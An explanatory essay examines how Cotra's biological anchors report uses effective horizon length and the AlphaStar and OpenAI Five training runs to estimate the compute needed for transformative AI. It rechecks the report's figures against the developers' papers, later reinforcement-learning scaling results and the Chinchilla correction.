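# AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as Evidence on Horizon Length in Cotra's Biological Anchors Report

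## What is effective horizon length, and how does it set the cost of training?

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI means AI that would raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, so that output doubles roughly every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether TAI had a realistic chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Cotra told Filan in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that the answer affects how much money to put into AI risk and how specific the funded work can be.

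Cotra asks how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a single model that, copied and deployed widely, would have this effect, and in what year a developer could afford them. She uses the human brain as the anchor because it is the one known example of general intelligence. Part 1 of the four-part draft covers the framework and the computation a transformative model would perform while running, and Part 2 covers the data it would need in training. In Part 3 she combines these into a probability distribution over the computation needed for training, and in Part 4 she estimates when developers could afford it. She announced the draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she asked for feedback and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her median date was about 2050. By the time of Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecast centred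 on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

Effective horizon length is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. It widens the range of training cost estimates more than almost any other input. In Part 3, Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty and treats every value from one second to several years as plausible. A year later, she told Filan it ranked second in importance, behind the computing power of the brain.

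Cotra's discussion of effective horizon length draws on two game-playing systems. DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, raise armies and fight in real time. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions. Both systems learned largely through self-play, in which a system plays against copies or versions of itself. They are relevant to horizon length because an early decision in either game can settle a match many minutes later.

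### What the term means

A subjective second is the amount of experience that a person would take one second to process. People read three or four words of non-technical prose per second, so in an example of Cotra's that Epoch AI quotes, three or four words count as one subjective second for a language model, however long the model takes to process them. A model that reads 3,500 words in a real second has processed about a thousand subjective seconds.

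The effective horizon length is how much experience a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and experience is measured in subjective seconds. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces Cotra's full wording.

In a supervised task, the trainer already has the right answers, so a model that reads a sentence and says whether it is true or false can get feedback as soon as the sentence ends. The horizon might then be the length of the sentence, about five subjective seconds for 18 words. A StarCraft model that plays a ten-minute match and is scored only on winning or losing gets one piece of feedback for the whole match, so its horizon is nearer 600 subjective seconds. In the interview, Cotra also gives the longer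 examples of an hour spent on a maths problem before checking the back of the book, and an animal that lives for years before it is clear whether it reproduced.

Delay lengthens the horizon because training can't use the effect of a choice until it appears. If a choice in minute two shows its effect in minute twelve, ten minutes of play must pass first. Noise lengthens the horizon because small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose one version of a StarCraft model wins 50 percent of its matches and a slightly altered version wins 51 percent. Each version must play roughly 20,000 matches before the gap is twice the size of the typical chance fluctuation. Cotra's list also includes sparse feedback, scores that track the real goal only loosely, and rare situations that matter a great deal, all of which have a similar effect. Delay and noise also compound. According to *Revisiting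 the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, estimates of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) vary more as the time horizon grows, and training then needs proportionally more samples.

In her calculations, Cotra seems to treat one horizon as one stretch of activity that ends in feedback, which here means one match, although the definition read literally would count all 20,000 matches as a single horizon. She considers horizon length separately from noise in the feedback. She gave Filan the example of an image classifier that is told only half the time whether it was right. It needs more images, but a computer can process them in parallel. Making a pot of coffee gives a clear signal of success, but only after a series of steps that have to happen in order. Cotra was willing to assume that noise on future tasks would resemble noise on present ones, so she left it inside constants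 fitted to existing systems. She would not assume the same of horizons, which had been getting longer as researchers moved to harder tasks.

Effective horizon length is easy to confuse with episode length and the discount horizon. Episode length is how long one run of the task lasts, such as a full match. The discount horizon is a setting in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Programmers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 steps. For Dota 2, Cotra puts a typical match at about 20 minutes and the horizon in OpenAI Five's training at only about 2 minutes. The 2-minute figure appears to be a discount horizon. In the interview, she speaks of 5 to 10 minutes for Dota and StarCraft.

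Effective horizon length depends on what the model has to learn and on how quickly feedback separates good changes from bad ones. It differs from the length of a match, which can be measured with a clock, and from the discount horizon, which can be found in the training code. If a trainer awards points for each sensible step, the effective horizon gets shorter even though the match lasts as long as before.

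A reader on a web forum objected early on to the definition's units. The reader pointed out that "how much data" suggests a unit of information, but Cotra measures the quantity in subjective seconds, and her formula for training compute needs seconds per sample. The reader considered it a leap of faith to convert data into seconds using the speed of a human brain. The units in the formula do cancel, because Part 3 states the unit as subjective seconds per effective horizon. The conversion is also fairly natural for reading or StarCraft, because people do both at a known pace. It is less clear what a subjective second would be for a model that predicts protein structures. The same reader also asked how the thought experiment about small changes to a model relates to the number the formula needs, which seems to me the harder objection to answer.

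 Nobody has run the comparison for a transformative task, so the horizon values in the report rest on judgement about when feedback would arrive.

### The cost formula

Cotra estimates the computation needed for training with one product:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

The last two factors, K × P^α, give the number of data points. Each data point is one effective horizon of experience, which lasts H subjective seconds, and the model performs F computations per subjective second. Multiplying F, H and the number of data points gives the total training computation. Cotra adds no term for the computation used to run the game or simulation in which the model trains.

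Cotra centres F for a transformative model on 1e16 FLOP (a 1 followed by 16 zeros), ten times her central estimate for the human brain. Human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, which is a reason to set F above the brain estimate, although a transformative model could need less computation if it were somewhat less capable than a person.

P is the number of parameters. Typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra expects a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second. That gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 parameters, centred near 3e14.

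K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with model size. At α = 0.8, doubling the parameters multiplies the number of data points by about 1.74. A larger model also does more computation per second, so a model ten times larger takes about 63 times as much compute to train.

The formula multiplies training compute by H. If feedback arrives once an hour instead of once a second, then under the formula, training the same model on the same number of data points takes 3,600 times as much compute. Whether real training runs behave this way is an empirical question.

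Cotra works through a small case in Part 3: training a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. This is meta-learning, in which training produces a model with its own ability to learn new skills quickly. People need several hours to get good at a new game, and she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and settles on at least 3e9 parameters and F = 1e11. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the calculation runs as follows:

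- Data points: 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e10
- Computation per data point: 3,600 × 1e11 = 3.6e14 FLOP
- Total: about 2e25 FLOP

At Cotra's price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic for 2020, that comes to $200 million. The formula printed in Part 3 uses 1e11, the value of F, for the parameter count, which would give about 4e26 FLOP and a cost near $4 billion. The stated result follows only with the 3e9 parameters named just before it, so 3e9 is the value to use.

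Cotra thinks nobody had demonstrated such a model by 2020 partly because it would have cost $200 million and earned little. This explanation depends heavily on H. With a horizon of one second, the same model would have cost about $65,000, and price would have been a much weaker explanation for its absence.

### Three bands

Cotra is unsure what value H would take for a transformative model, so she divides the possible values into three bands and estimates the training compute for each. Within each band, she spreads probability evenly across orders of magnitude.

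| Band | Range of H | Median H | Median training cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |

The text of Part 3 starts the long band at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip. A band from there to 32 years would have a median of about two months instead of the stated one year, and it would overlap the medium band. Starting at 1e6 seconds, or 1.7 weeks, gives the right median and makes all three bands equally wide, as Cotra says. Epoch AI's summary also starts the band there, but it swaps two of the weights, giving 15 percent to short horizons and 20 percent to long ones. The remaining 35 percent in Part 3 covers estimates that do not use these bands and includes 10 percent for the possibility that every estimate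 is too low.

The weights are judgement calls. Cotra treats the long band as a naive default. Natural selection shaped the human ability to learn quickly, and its feedback came about once a generation, so training a model to learn as well as people do might need feedback over a similar timescale. She thinks shortcuts could plausibly reduce that timescale by two or three orders of magnitude, to within the medium band, which is why that band gets the most weight. The short band represents the view of several researchers she spoke to that learning to predict what comes next will account for most of the training compute.

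Another difficulty is that most tasks mix horizons. StarCraft requires constant reflexes, tactics several times a match, and strategy over the whole match. Cotra tries a simple model in which horizons increase in tenfold steps from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q = 0.8 and 4.4 years if q = 0.2. Nobody knew what q should be or whether the model was right.

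The median cost rises from 1e31 FLOP in the short band to 1e38 FLOP in the long band, a factor of ten million. The median horizons differ by a factor of only one million, and since H is a plain multiplier in the formula, the costs should differ by the same factor. Rounding probably explains the discrepancy. The medium band works out at about 1e30 FLOP per second of horizon, which would put the short band at 3e31 and the long band at 3e37. Part 3 rounds these outwards to 1e31 and 1e38, while Epoch AI lists 1e32 and 1e37, a gap of only five orders of magnitude.

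Even the cheapest of the three was far too expensive to run in 2020. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, 1e31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world's output for the year. The forecast therefore depends on how fast the cost falls and budgets grow. In Epoch AI's account of Part 4, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years after 2025. If all three trends continued without limit, they would close the gap of seven orders of magnitude between short-horizon and long-horizon runs in about 18 years. Cotra caps each trend, so the wait in her model is longer.

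## What does the report infer from AlphaStar and OpenAI Five?

The case for long horizons starts from how much practice present-day systems need. In Part 3, Cotra puts AlphaStar's training at 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI Five's at 7,000 years of Dota, whereas professional players train for a few years. She also cites GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which trained on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). A person would need about 3,000 years to read that much. Elsewhere in Part 3, she uses Dota to argue that short horizons may be enough, StarCraft to show that one task can mix several timescales, and AlphaStar's training computation to rule out very low estimates.

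### How much the two systems played

Neither figure for the games matches what the developers published. After the April 2019 match, OpenAI put OpenAI Five's experience at about 45,000 years of self-play, more than six times the number in Part 3. The project's technical paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), reports 180 days of actual training. At OpenAI's average of 250 years of play a day, that also comes to 45,000 years.

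The 7,000 years probably refer to a second model, Rerun, which the team trained from scratch after the match, using the final version of the game and a settled design. Berner and colleagues list about 56,000 rounds of training with 32 updates each, and nearly a million moments of play per update, 0.133 seconds apart. That is about 7,400 years, or slightly less after allowing for data that the system used more than once. Part 3 does not explain its figure, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Much of the 45,000 years is therefore due to how the project developed, with the team changing the network or the game more than twenty times during training.

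Both totals count each match once, regardless of how many players are in it. When OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of Dota a day, The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also gave the figure as 900 years, counting each of the five heroes separately. A person plays one hero, so the larger number is the fairer comparison with a professional's career.

Part 3's figure of 400,000 years of play for AlphaStar looks too high. DeepMind's 2019 paper in *Nature* gives no total in years, but we can estimate one from the training speeds it reports. DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents for 44 days. Each agent's learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, using every step twice, and a step covered roughly 0.37 seconds of play. At those rates, the whole league played about 13,300 years, or 1,100 years per agent. Part 3's figure is thirty times the league's total,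 so counting all the agents instead of one can't explain the difference.

By the developers' numbers, OpenAI Five played more than three times as much as AlphaStar, but by Part 3's, AlphaStar played 57 times as much. The argument doesn't depend on which system needed more play, and both still played thousands of times as much as a professional does.

### From slow learning to long horizons

Cotra gets from these totals to a horizon of months or years in four steps:

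1. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, needs far more experience than a person does to learn the same thing.
2. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.
3. Researchers are unlikely to design an algorithm that efficient by hand, so they would need meta-learning.
4. Meta-learning may need a horizon of about a generation, her naive default, because natural selection took many generations to produce fast learners.

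OpenAI agreed that learning was slow. It said its methods needed amounts of experience that were potentially impractical outside a game or simulation, and called reducing them a next challenge. But a professional player had a lifetime of learning before opening the game. Someone new to StarCraft already knows what a wall is and that an opponent has plans. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues showed how much such knowledge helps. People finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when its objects were disguised. OpenAI Five had to learn everything from Dota itself. AlphaStar had a modest head start, because DeepMind first trained it to imitate 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play.

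Counting the human player's whole life as training shrinks the gap but leaves it large. Cotra assumes a person needs a billion seconds, about 32 years, to reach peak productivity. AlphaStar's league played for about 420 times that long, and OpenAI Five for about 1,400 times. Also counting what evolution built into the player would help Cotra's case, since she argues that training has to supply what evolution supplied.

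Network size is a more serious complication. OpenAI Five had 159 million parameters, while the human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a wasteful training method from that of a small network. OpenAI also had little reason to limit the number of games. Berner and colleagues found that reusing data two or three times could halve the speed of training, so they kept generating new games.

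Cotra argues that a transformative model would have to learn as efficiently as a person because its effect would be so large. To speed up growth tenfold within a few years, one model would have to take on a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of research, and either would involve material that was missing from its training. That seems right for research, where the problems are new and nobody has a simulator. It is less clear for routine work. A developer can train a model once and then copy it, so a thousand years of practice may be acceptable for a job that rarely changes. Cotra herself thinks short-horizon models could automate more than 5 percent of economically valuable labour, or make it much more efficient.

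Cotra expects meta-learning because gradient descent has been used for decades without a dramatic gain in sample efficiency. In 2020 she could cite few successes. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but she noted that a person could do most such tasks in under a minute from the description alone. However, GPT-3 acquired this ability by predicting the next token, which has about the shortest possible horizon, so at least some meta-learning does not need a long horizon.

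The step from generations to horizons is the weakest. Natural selection could act on learning ability only after it had affected survival and reproduction, but a trainer can test learning directly by setting a new task and measuring progress. In Cotra's example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games, the horizon is one hour. She also says that a mouse-sized model trained for learning should learn better than a mouse, because evolution selected mice for survival in the wild. By the same reasoning, the trainer could use a horizon much shorter than a mouse's life. The argument still has some force for skills that take months to acquire, such as becoming familiar with a field of research, because testing how fast a model learns them could also take months.

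AlphaStar and OpenAI Five support only the claim that current training is slow. At ten minutes a game, 13,300 years of StarCraft is about 700 million games, so a very large amount of practice can consist entirely of short episodes. In the formula for training compute, inefficient learning raises the number of data points but leaves the horizon length, H, unchanged, so someone could accept every figure for the two games and still set H at ten minutes.

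### Dota as evidence for short horizons

Cotra also gives reasons why the horizon might be shorter. One is that long-term behaviour may be simple. She imagines an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and is rewarded only for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes many short examples (N), while learning to keep moving left takes only a few long ones (M). The average horizon is then (N + 10,000M)/(N + M), which is about two steps with a million short examples and a hundred long ones.

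Cotra suggests that Dota may be a real case of this. OpenAI Five could manage with a 2-minute horizon in a 20-minute game largely because its combat tactics made up for mediocre strategy, so it may have needed fewer long examples than short ones.

Berner and colleagues instead put a game at about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions, and mention wins in under 20 minutes only for an early version that gambled on large fights. The discount horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds in the original run and from 180 to 360 seconds in Rerun. Two minutes falls within the original range, but the paper specifies a 2-minute horizon only for a side task, in which the network predicted which enemy buildings a hero would soon help destroy. The broad point still holds, because Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a horizon of six minutes, far shorter than a full game.

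Planning more than two minutes ahead still helped somewhat. OpenAI took a skilled agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and continued training it with several other horizons. Its win rate against the starting version rose with the horizon up to the longest settings they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains tapered off. A reward one full horizon away also still counts for about 37 percent of its value, so a discount horizon is not a sharp cutoff.

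The paper doesn't score tactics and strategy separately, so it doesn't show whether the strategy was mediocre. OpenAI Five did have tactical advantages. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person, and it took in all the visible information at once, while a human player has to click around the map. But it also concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, as people do, and avoided fights when it was behind. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games, counting those that its opponents abandoned, so if its strategy had large weaknesses, few teams found them.

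The network also had less strategy to learn than a human player. Scripts decided the order in which heroes acquired items and abilities, and the system supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes. A separate search program drafted heroes using the network's win predictions. A strong amateur player, commenting on *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot, aims to beat world*, a forum post about the 2018 version, thought the restrictions let the system avoid much of the game's long-term planning.

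The reward contained strategic knowledge too. Team members who knew Dota well gave the agent points for actions such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues call these extra signals important for successful training. If gold reliably leads to victory, an agent rewarded for collecting it gets useful feedback before the game ends. Cotra lists short-term proxies like these as a separate way to shorten horizons. They explain the Dota result at least as well as the idea that strategy is simple does.

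The training method shortened the wait for feedback further. The machines that ran the games sent off their data after every 34 seconds of play. The algorithm could judge a move before the game ended by combining the rewards so far with the network's estimate of future rewards. A fairly early version of Rerun could already predict roughly which situations lead to a win. These details suggest an effective horizon well below 45 minutes, but nobody measured it.

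### Averaging over several timescales

Cotra expected AI systems in games that mix reflexes, tactics and strategy, like StarCraft, to be most impressive at the fast skills, because they practice those most. Turning this mixture into a single value of H requires knowing how much of the training data each timescale needs.

Cotra describes three views, including the one behind the short band, that prediction accounts for nearly all the training compute. Another is that a model must spend perhaps 1 or 10 percent of its data on long tasks. If 1 percent of the data points last a year each, the average is at least about 3.7 days, however short the rest are. She leaned towards this view when she began, but ended up very uncertain.

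The third view is her model of tenfold steps, in which each timescale takes a share q of the remaining data. The last of its ten timescales takes whatever is left, so the average horizon in seconds is:

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + … + (10(1 − q))^8] + (10(1 − q))^9

At q = 0.8, 80 percent of the data points last one second, 16 percent last ten seconds and 3.2 percent last a hundred. Only about one in two million lasts 32 years, but these account for 512 seconds of the 921-second average length. The table adds two values of q that Part 3 does not discuss.

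| q | Average horizon | Part due to the longest timescale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.9 seconds | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 seconds | 11% |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 97% |

Each step up in timescale makes the data points ten times longer and multiplies the remaining share by 1 − q. Each successive timescale therefore adds less to the average than the one before if q is above 0.9, and more if q is below it. Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.8 lengthens the average horizon almost five-hundredfold.

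The average also depends on the longest timescale in the list. If the list stops at 1,000 seconds, roughly the length of a StarCraft game, the average is 14 seconds at q = 0.8 and about 9 minutes at q = 0.2. The value of q is not known for either AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Cotra doubts that anyone can say what fraction of an agent's capacity goes to each skill, or even that dividing capacity this way makes sense.

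### AlphaStar's compute as a floor

AlphaStar's training took about 1e23 FLOP, which Cotra treats as the largest training run of 2019. She argues that a transformative model must need more than this, because otherwise some company would probably have trained one already. She sets the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero and leaves the probabilities of requirements above 1e27 FLOP unchanged. Between the two, the reduction shrinks evenly with each order of magnitude, so a requirement of 1e25 FLOP would lose about half its probability.

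The adjustment removes about 30 percent of the probability from Cotra's Lifetime Anchor, an estimate based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32. It removes about 10 percent from the short-horizon estimate and under 5 percent from each of the others.

This argument is about markets and doesn't depend on how long AlphaStar's games lasted. It does depend on the training being cheap. Cotra puts the cost at around $1 million, which follows from her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. She calls that price too optimistic for the years before 2020, so AlphaStar probably cost more. Even at $10 million, large companies could easily have afforded the run.

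Companies might not have known what to train. Cotra's estimates allow researchers roughly two to five years to work out a method using the techniques of 2020. If a cheap method existed but took four years to find, no company would have been profiting from it in 2020.

Part 3 doesn't say whether 1e23 FLOP covers the whole league or one agent. If it covers one agent, the league used about 1e24 FLOP, which is still at the low end of the range Cotra penalises. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues report 770 petaflop/s-days at the time of the championship match, or about 6.7e22 FLOP. That figure counts only updating the network, which accounted for about 30 percent of the spending. Choosing moves during the training games and running the games themselves each took another 30 percent.

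This kind of floor rises as developers train larger models that don't transform the economy. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting tool, makes a similar adjustment at around 1e25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run when Epoch AI built it.

Cotra also uses the AlphaStar figure to argue against extremely high estimates of the computation a transformative model would need. By one of her rough estimates, the brains of our animal ancestors together performed 3e24 FLOP every second, so AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. A jellyfish and a StarCraft player are hard to compare, but she takes the comparison as one reason to think that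 a transformative model would probably need no more computation than evolution used.

### No curve through the two games

Part 3 of Cotra's report uses AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as examples but does not fit a curve of training compute against horizon length to them. The constants K and α in her formula for training compute come from Part 2.

One can also use the formula to estimate Dota's horizon length from the amount of training. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a network of 159 million parameters needs about 6.2 billion data points. Dividing OpenAI Five's 45,000 years by that number gives 230 seconds per data point, while Rerun's 7,400 years give 38 seconds. Both runs used the same game and final network design, but Rerun produced the better player despite its shorter implied horizon. Fitting a curve would also require systems whose horizons differ widely. StarCraft games last about 10 minutes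 and Dota games about 45, a small difference compared with the nine orders of magnitude that the three bands cover.

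## Does training cost rise in proportion to horizon length?

Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to horizon length. When an early reader asked why the relation should be so simple, Cotra agreed that its form was uncertain but expected it to hold in clean, artificial cases. Her example was an Atari or StarCraft game with a blank frame inserted between every two normal ones, which should double the compute. In that example, the model only has to process more frames. When feedback on a decision arrives later, the model may also need a different number of data points, and the formula has no term for that.

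### Working backwards from three systems

Dividing a system's total experience by K × P^α, as with the two Dota runs above, gives the horizon length its training implies. Cotra does not calculate this, but her experience figures and example constants are enough to do so for all three systems.

| System | Experience | Parameters | Data points (K × P^α) | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,000 years | 175 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.06 seconds |
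| OpenAI Five | 7,000 years | 159 million | 6.2 billion | 36 seconds |
| AlphaStar | 400,000 years | 139 million | 5.6 billion | 38 minutes |

GPT-3 has the shortest implied horizon, as expected for a model that gets feedback on every token. The individual values make less sense. A person reads a token in about 0.3 seconds, so GPT-3's implied horizon is less than a fifth of a token. It is this short because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far fewer tokens than the formula gives for a network of its size.

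AlphaStar's implied horizon is over 60 times OpenAI Five's, although StarCraft games are shorter than Dota games. Most of that gap comes from the doubtful figure of 400,000 years. The lower totals implied by DeepMind's training speeds would give a horizon of about 6 seconds for one agent, or 75 seconds for the whole league.

The figure of 36 seconds for OpenAI Five is also hard to interpret. It is far shorter than the final discount horizon of 14 minutes, but far longer than the stretch of play through which each update traced errors back, which *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives as 2.1 seconds.

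These numbers can't confirm the formula, because H is whatever value makes the equation balance, so it includes the effect of anything else that lengthened or shortened a training run. AlphaStar, for example, began by imitating people. DeepMind (2019) reported that this stage alone produced an agent that beat the game's built-in "Elite" AI in 95 percent of games. Imitation saved some self-play, which makes the implied horizon shorter, while training a league of opponents made it longer. The developers also stopped at different levels of skill, and none of them was looking for the smallest run that would reach a given level. A real test would hold the task fixed, train networks of many sizes and change only the horizon.

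### Changing only the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, ran a test of this kind at OpenAI. They first needed a measure of skill that improves smoothly with compute, which game scores often do not. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it scores 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. They therefore rated each agent by the least compute with which a network of any size in the same family could reach its score. They call this intrinsic performance, I, and found that it follows a simple law:

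I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the game. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. The first term on the right shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as E grows. Compute is proportional to N × E, so each compute budget C has a best trade-off between N and E. The best network size grows as C^a, where a = 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). Cotra's α is then (1 − a)/a.

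Hilton and colleagues fitted this law to three kinds of task: simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and labelling handwritten digits. For Dota 2, they trained networks ranging from 512 parameters to 134 million.

| Task | a | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 1.5 to 0.5 |
| One-on-one Dota 2 | 0.76 | 0.3 |
| Digit labelling | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.5 to 0.25 |
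| Language, as measured in 2022 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cotra's example | 0.56 | 0.8 |

The choice of exponent matters a great deal over a long extrapolation. From 100 million parameters to the 3e14 of Cotra's central estimate, the data requirement grows by a factor over 25,000 times larger with an α of 1 than with the Dota value. Hilton and colleagues warn against taking their exponents literally, and think careful measurement might give a = 0.5 for every task.

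They varied the horizon only in the digit task. At each step, the agent sees a random digit, labels it and immediately gets a reward of 1 or 0. With a horizon of 1, the training algorithm credits each label with only its own reward. With a longer horizon, it also credits the label with rewards for later digits, which the label could not have affected. Lengthening the horizon therefore makes it harder to work out which action earned which reward, without changing the task.

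Hilton and colleagues also derived what should happen. The later rewards are pure noise here, and they carry weights of γ, γ² and so on, so together they add γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … times the variance of a single reward. With γ set to 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon in steps, that sum equals (h + 1/h − 2)/4. The variance of the gradient is then a fixed amount that belongs to the task plus an amount that grows almost in line with h. The number of samples has to rise in proportion to that variance, so the total should be close to:

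samples = A + B × h

This is an affine function, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero. The experiment largely supported this prediction. For horizons from 1 to 256, the number of labels an agent needed to reach a 1 percent error rate stayed close to a straight line. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the number fell as the horizon grew, and Hilton and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings caused this.

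### Why the constant term matters

Cotra's formula has the B × h part but no A. When A is large, lengthening a short horizon costs very little. Hilton and colleagues' fitted equations show by how much, if one works out the compute at which a network of a million parameters becomes the best choice:

| Horizon in steps | Compute, relative to a horizon of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 2.4 |
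| 128 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 4.8 |

A horizon 256 times as long raised the cost about fivefold. The ratios are rough, partly because the larger networks had not trained for long enough at the longest horizons, but the increase is far from proportional. The ratios imply that A is equivalent to about 66 steps of horizon. Once the horizon is much longer than that, doubling it nearly doubles the cost, as Cotra assumed.

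If researchers measure the data requirement with immediate feedback and multiply it by H to estimate the requirement for a long horizon, they wrongly multiply the constant term A as well. In the digit task, this would overstate the data requirement for a very long horizon by a factor of nearly 70. For a transformative model, the factor could be much larger or close to 1, since nobody knows what A would be. Hilton and colleagues say that their result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis, but that it is unclear whether A is negligible for any realistic range of tasks.

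Their comparison across tasks gives weaker support. A network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digit task with a horizon of 1, and they suggest that Dota's longer horizon could be the reason. If training on the digit task kept rising along the same straight line as the horizon grew, it would reach a 2,000-fold increase at a horizon of about 130,000 steps, which is over six times the number of decisions in a full match of five-a-side Dota. The line for Dota could be steeper, but Dota is also much harder to learn than ten digits, and that may account for much of the difference.

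The digit task leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. The agent's label has no effect on which digit comes next, so the agent never has to set something up now to benefit later, or search for a rare sequence of actions that leads to a reward. Hilton and colleagues think that in a realistic task, the discount setting only puts an upper limit on the horizon, and the actual horizon depends on how late the rewards come for whatever the agent is currently learning. That delay may grow during training as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback.

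Their fits also help show whether OpenAI Five learned slowly because its network was small, which the 7,000 years of Dota left unclear. Extrapolating to an infinitely wide network, they estimated that it would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much one-on-one Dota as a person would to reach the same level. They call the estimate crude, and the person brings years of other experience to the game, but it suggests that a larger network alone would not have closed the gap.

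### The Chinchilla correction

In 2022, DeepMind changed the accepted value of α for language models. It trained over 400 models of varying size on varying amounts of text and found that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, which means α = 1. It then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using the same compute as its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, but four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Earlier work had put α at around 0.73, partly because researchers had compared snapshots from a single training run, when each compute budget needed its own run with its own learning-rate schedule. Hilton and colleagues also used snapshots, because separate runs would have taken too much compute, and this is one reason they distrust their exponents.

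In a comment on a post by nostalgebraist, *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton worked out how raising α from 0.8 to 1 would affect Cotra's report. If a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current models, this requires ten times as much compute, because 100,000^0.2 = 10. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for someone who relied on the estimates based on neural networks.

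A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. At 3e14 parameters, K × P^α is about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. The Chinchilla result is about 20 tokens per parameter, which raises the data requirement about ninefold. The Chinchilla result also explains GPT-3's odd implied horizon, since by this rule OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a twelfth of the ideal amount of text.

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the news should make the forecast earlier, because developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world but pointed out that Cotra's brain anchor fixes the size of the model, so a finding that models of a given size need more data can only raise her estimate. Kokotajlo proposed lowering the estimated number of parameters. That seems right to me in principle, although the brain anchor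 gives no way to estimate by how much. The effect on Cotra's forecast is smaller than tenfold, because Part 2 already puts substantial weight on values of α at or above 1.

Chinchilla provides no evidence about H because every model in the study predicted the next token, so the horizon never changed. The correction is about one order of magnitude, whereas Cotra's range for H spans nine.

### Can anyone know the horizon in advance?

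*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch AI researcher, argues that H is of little use for forecasting even if the formula is right, though it explicitly presents this as a weak conclusion. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second and running a company gives it over months or years, so on the simple reading their horizons differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. But using the length of the whole job probably gives too high an estimate, because someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the useful feedback far sooner. Nobody knows how to break the job down into shorter tasks or how much each one matters.

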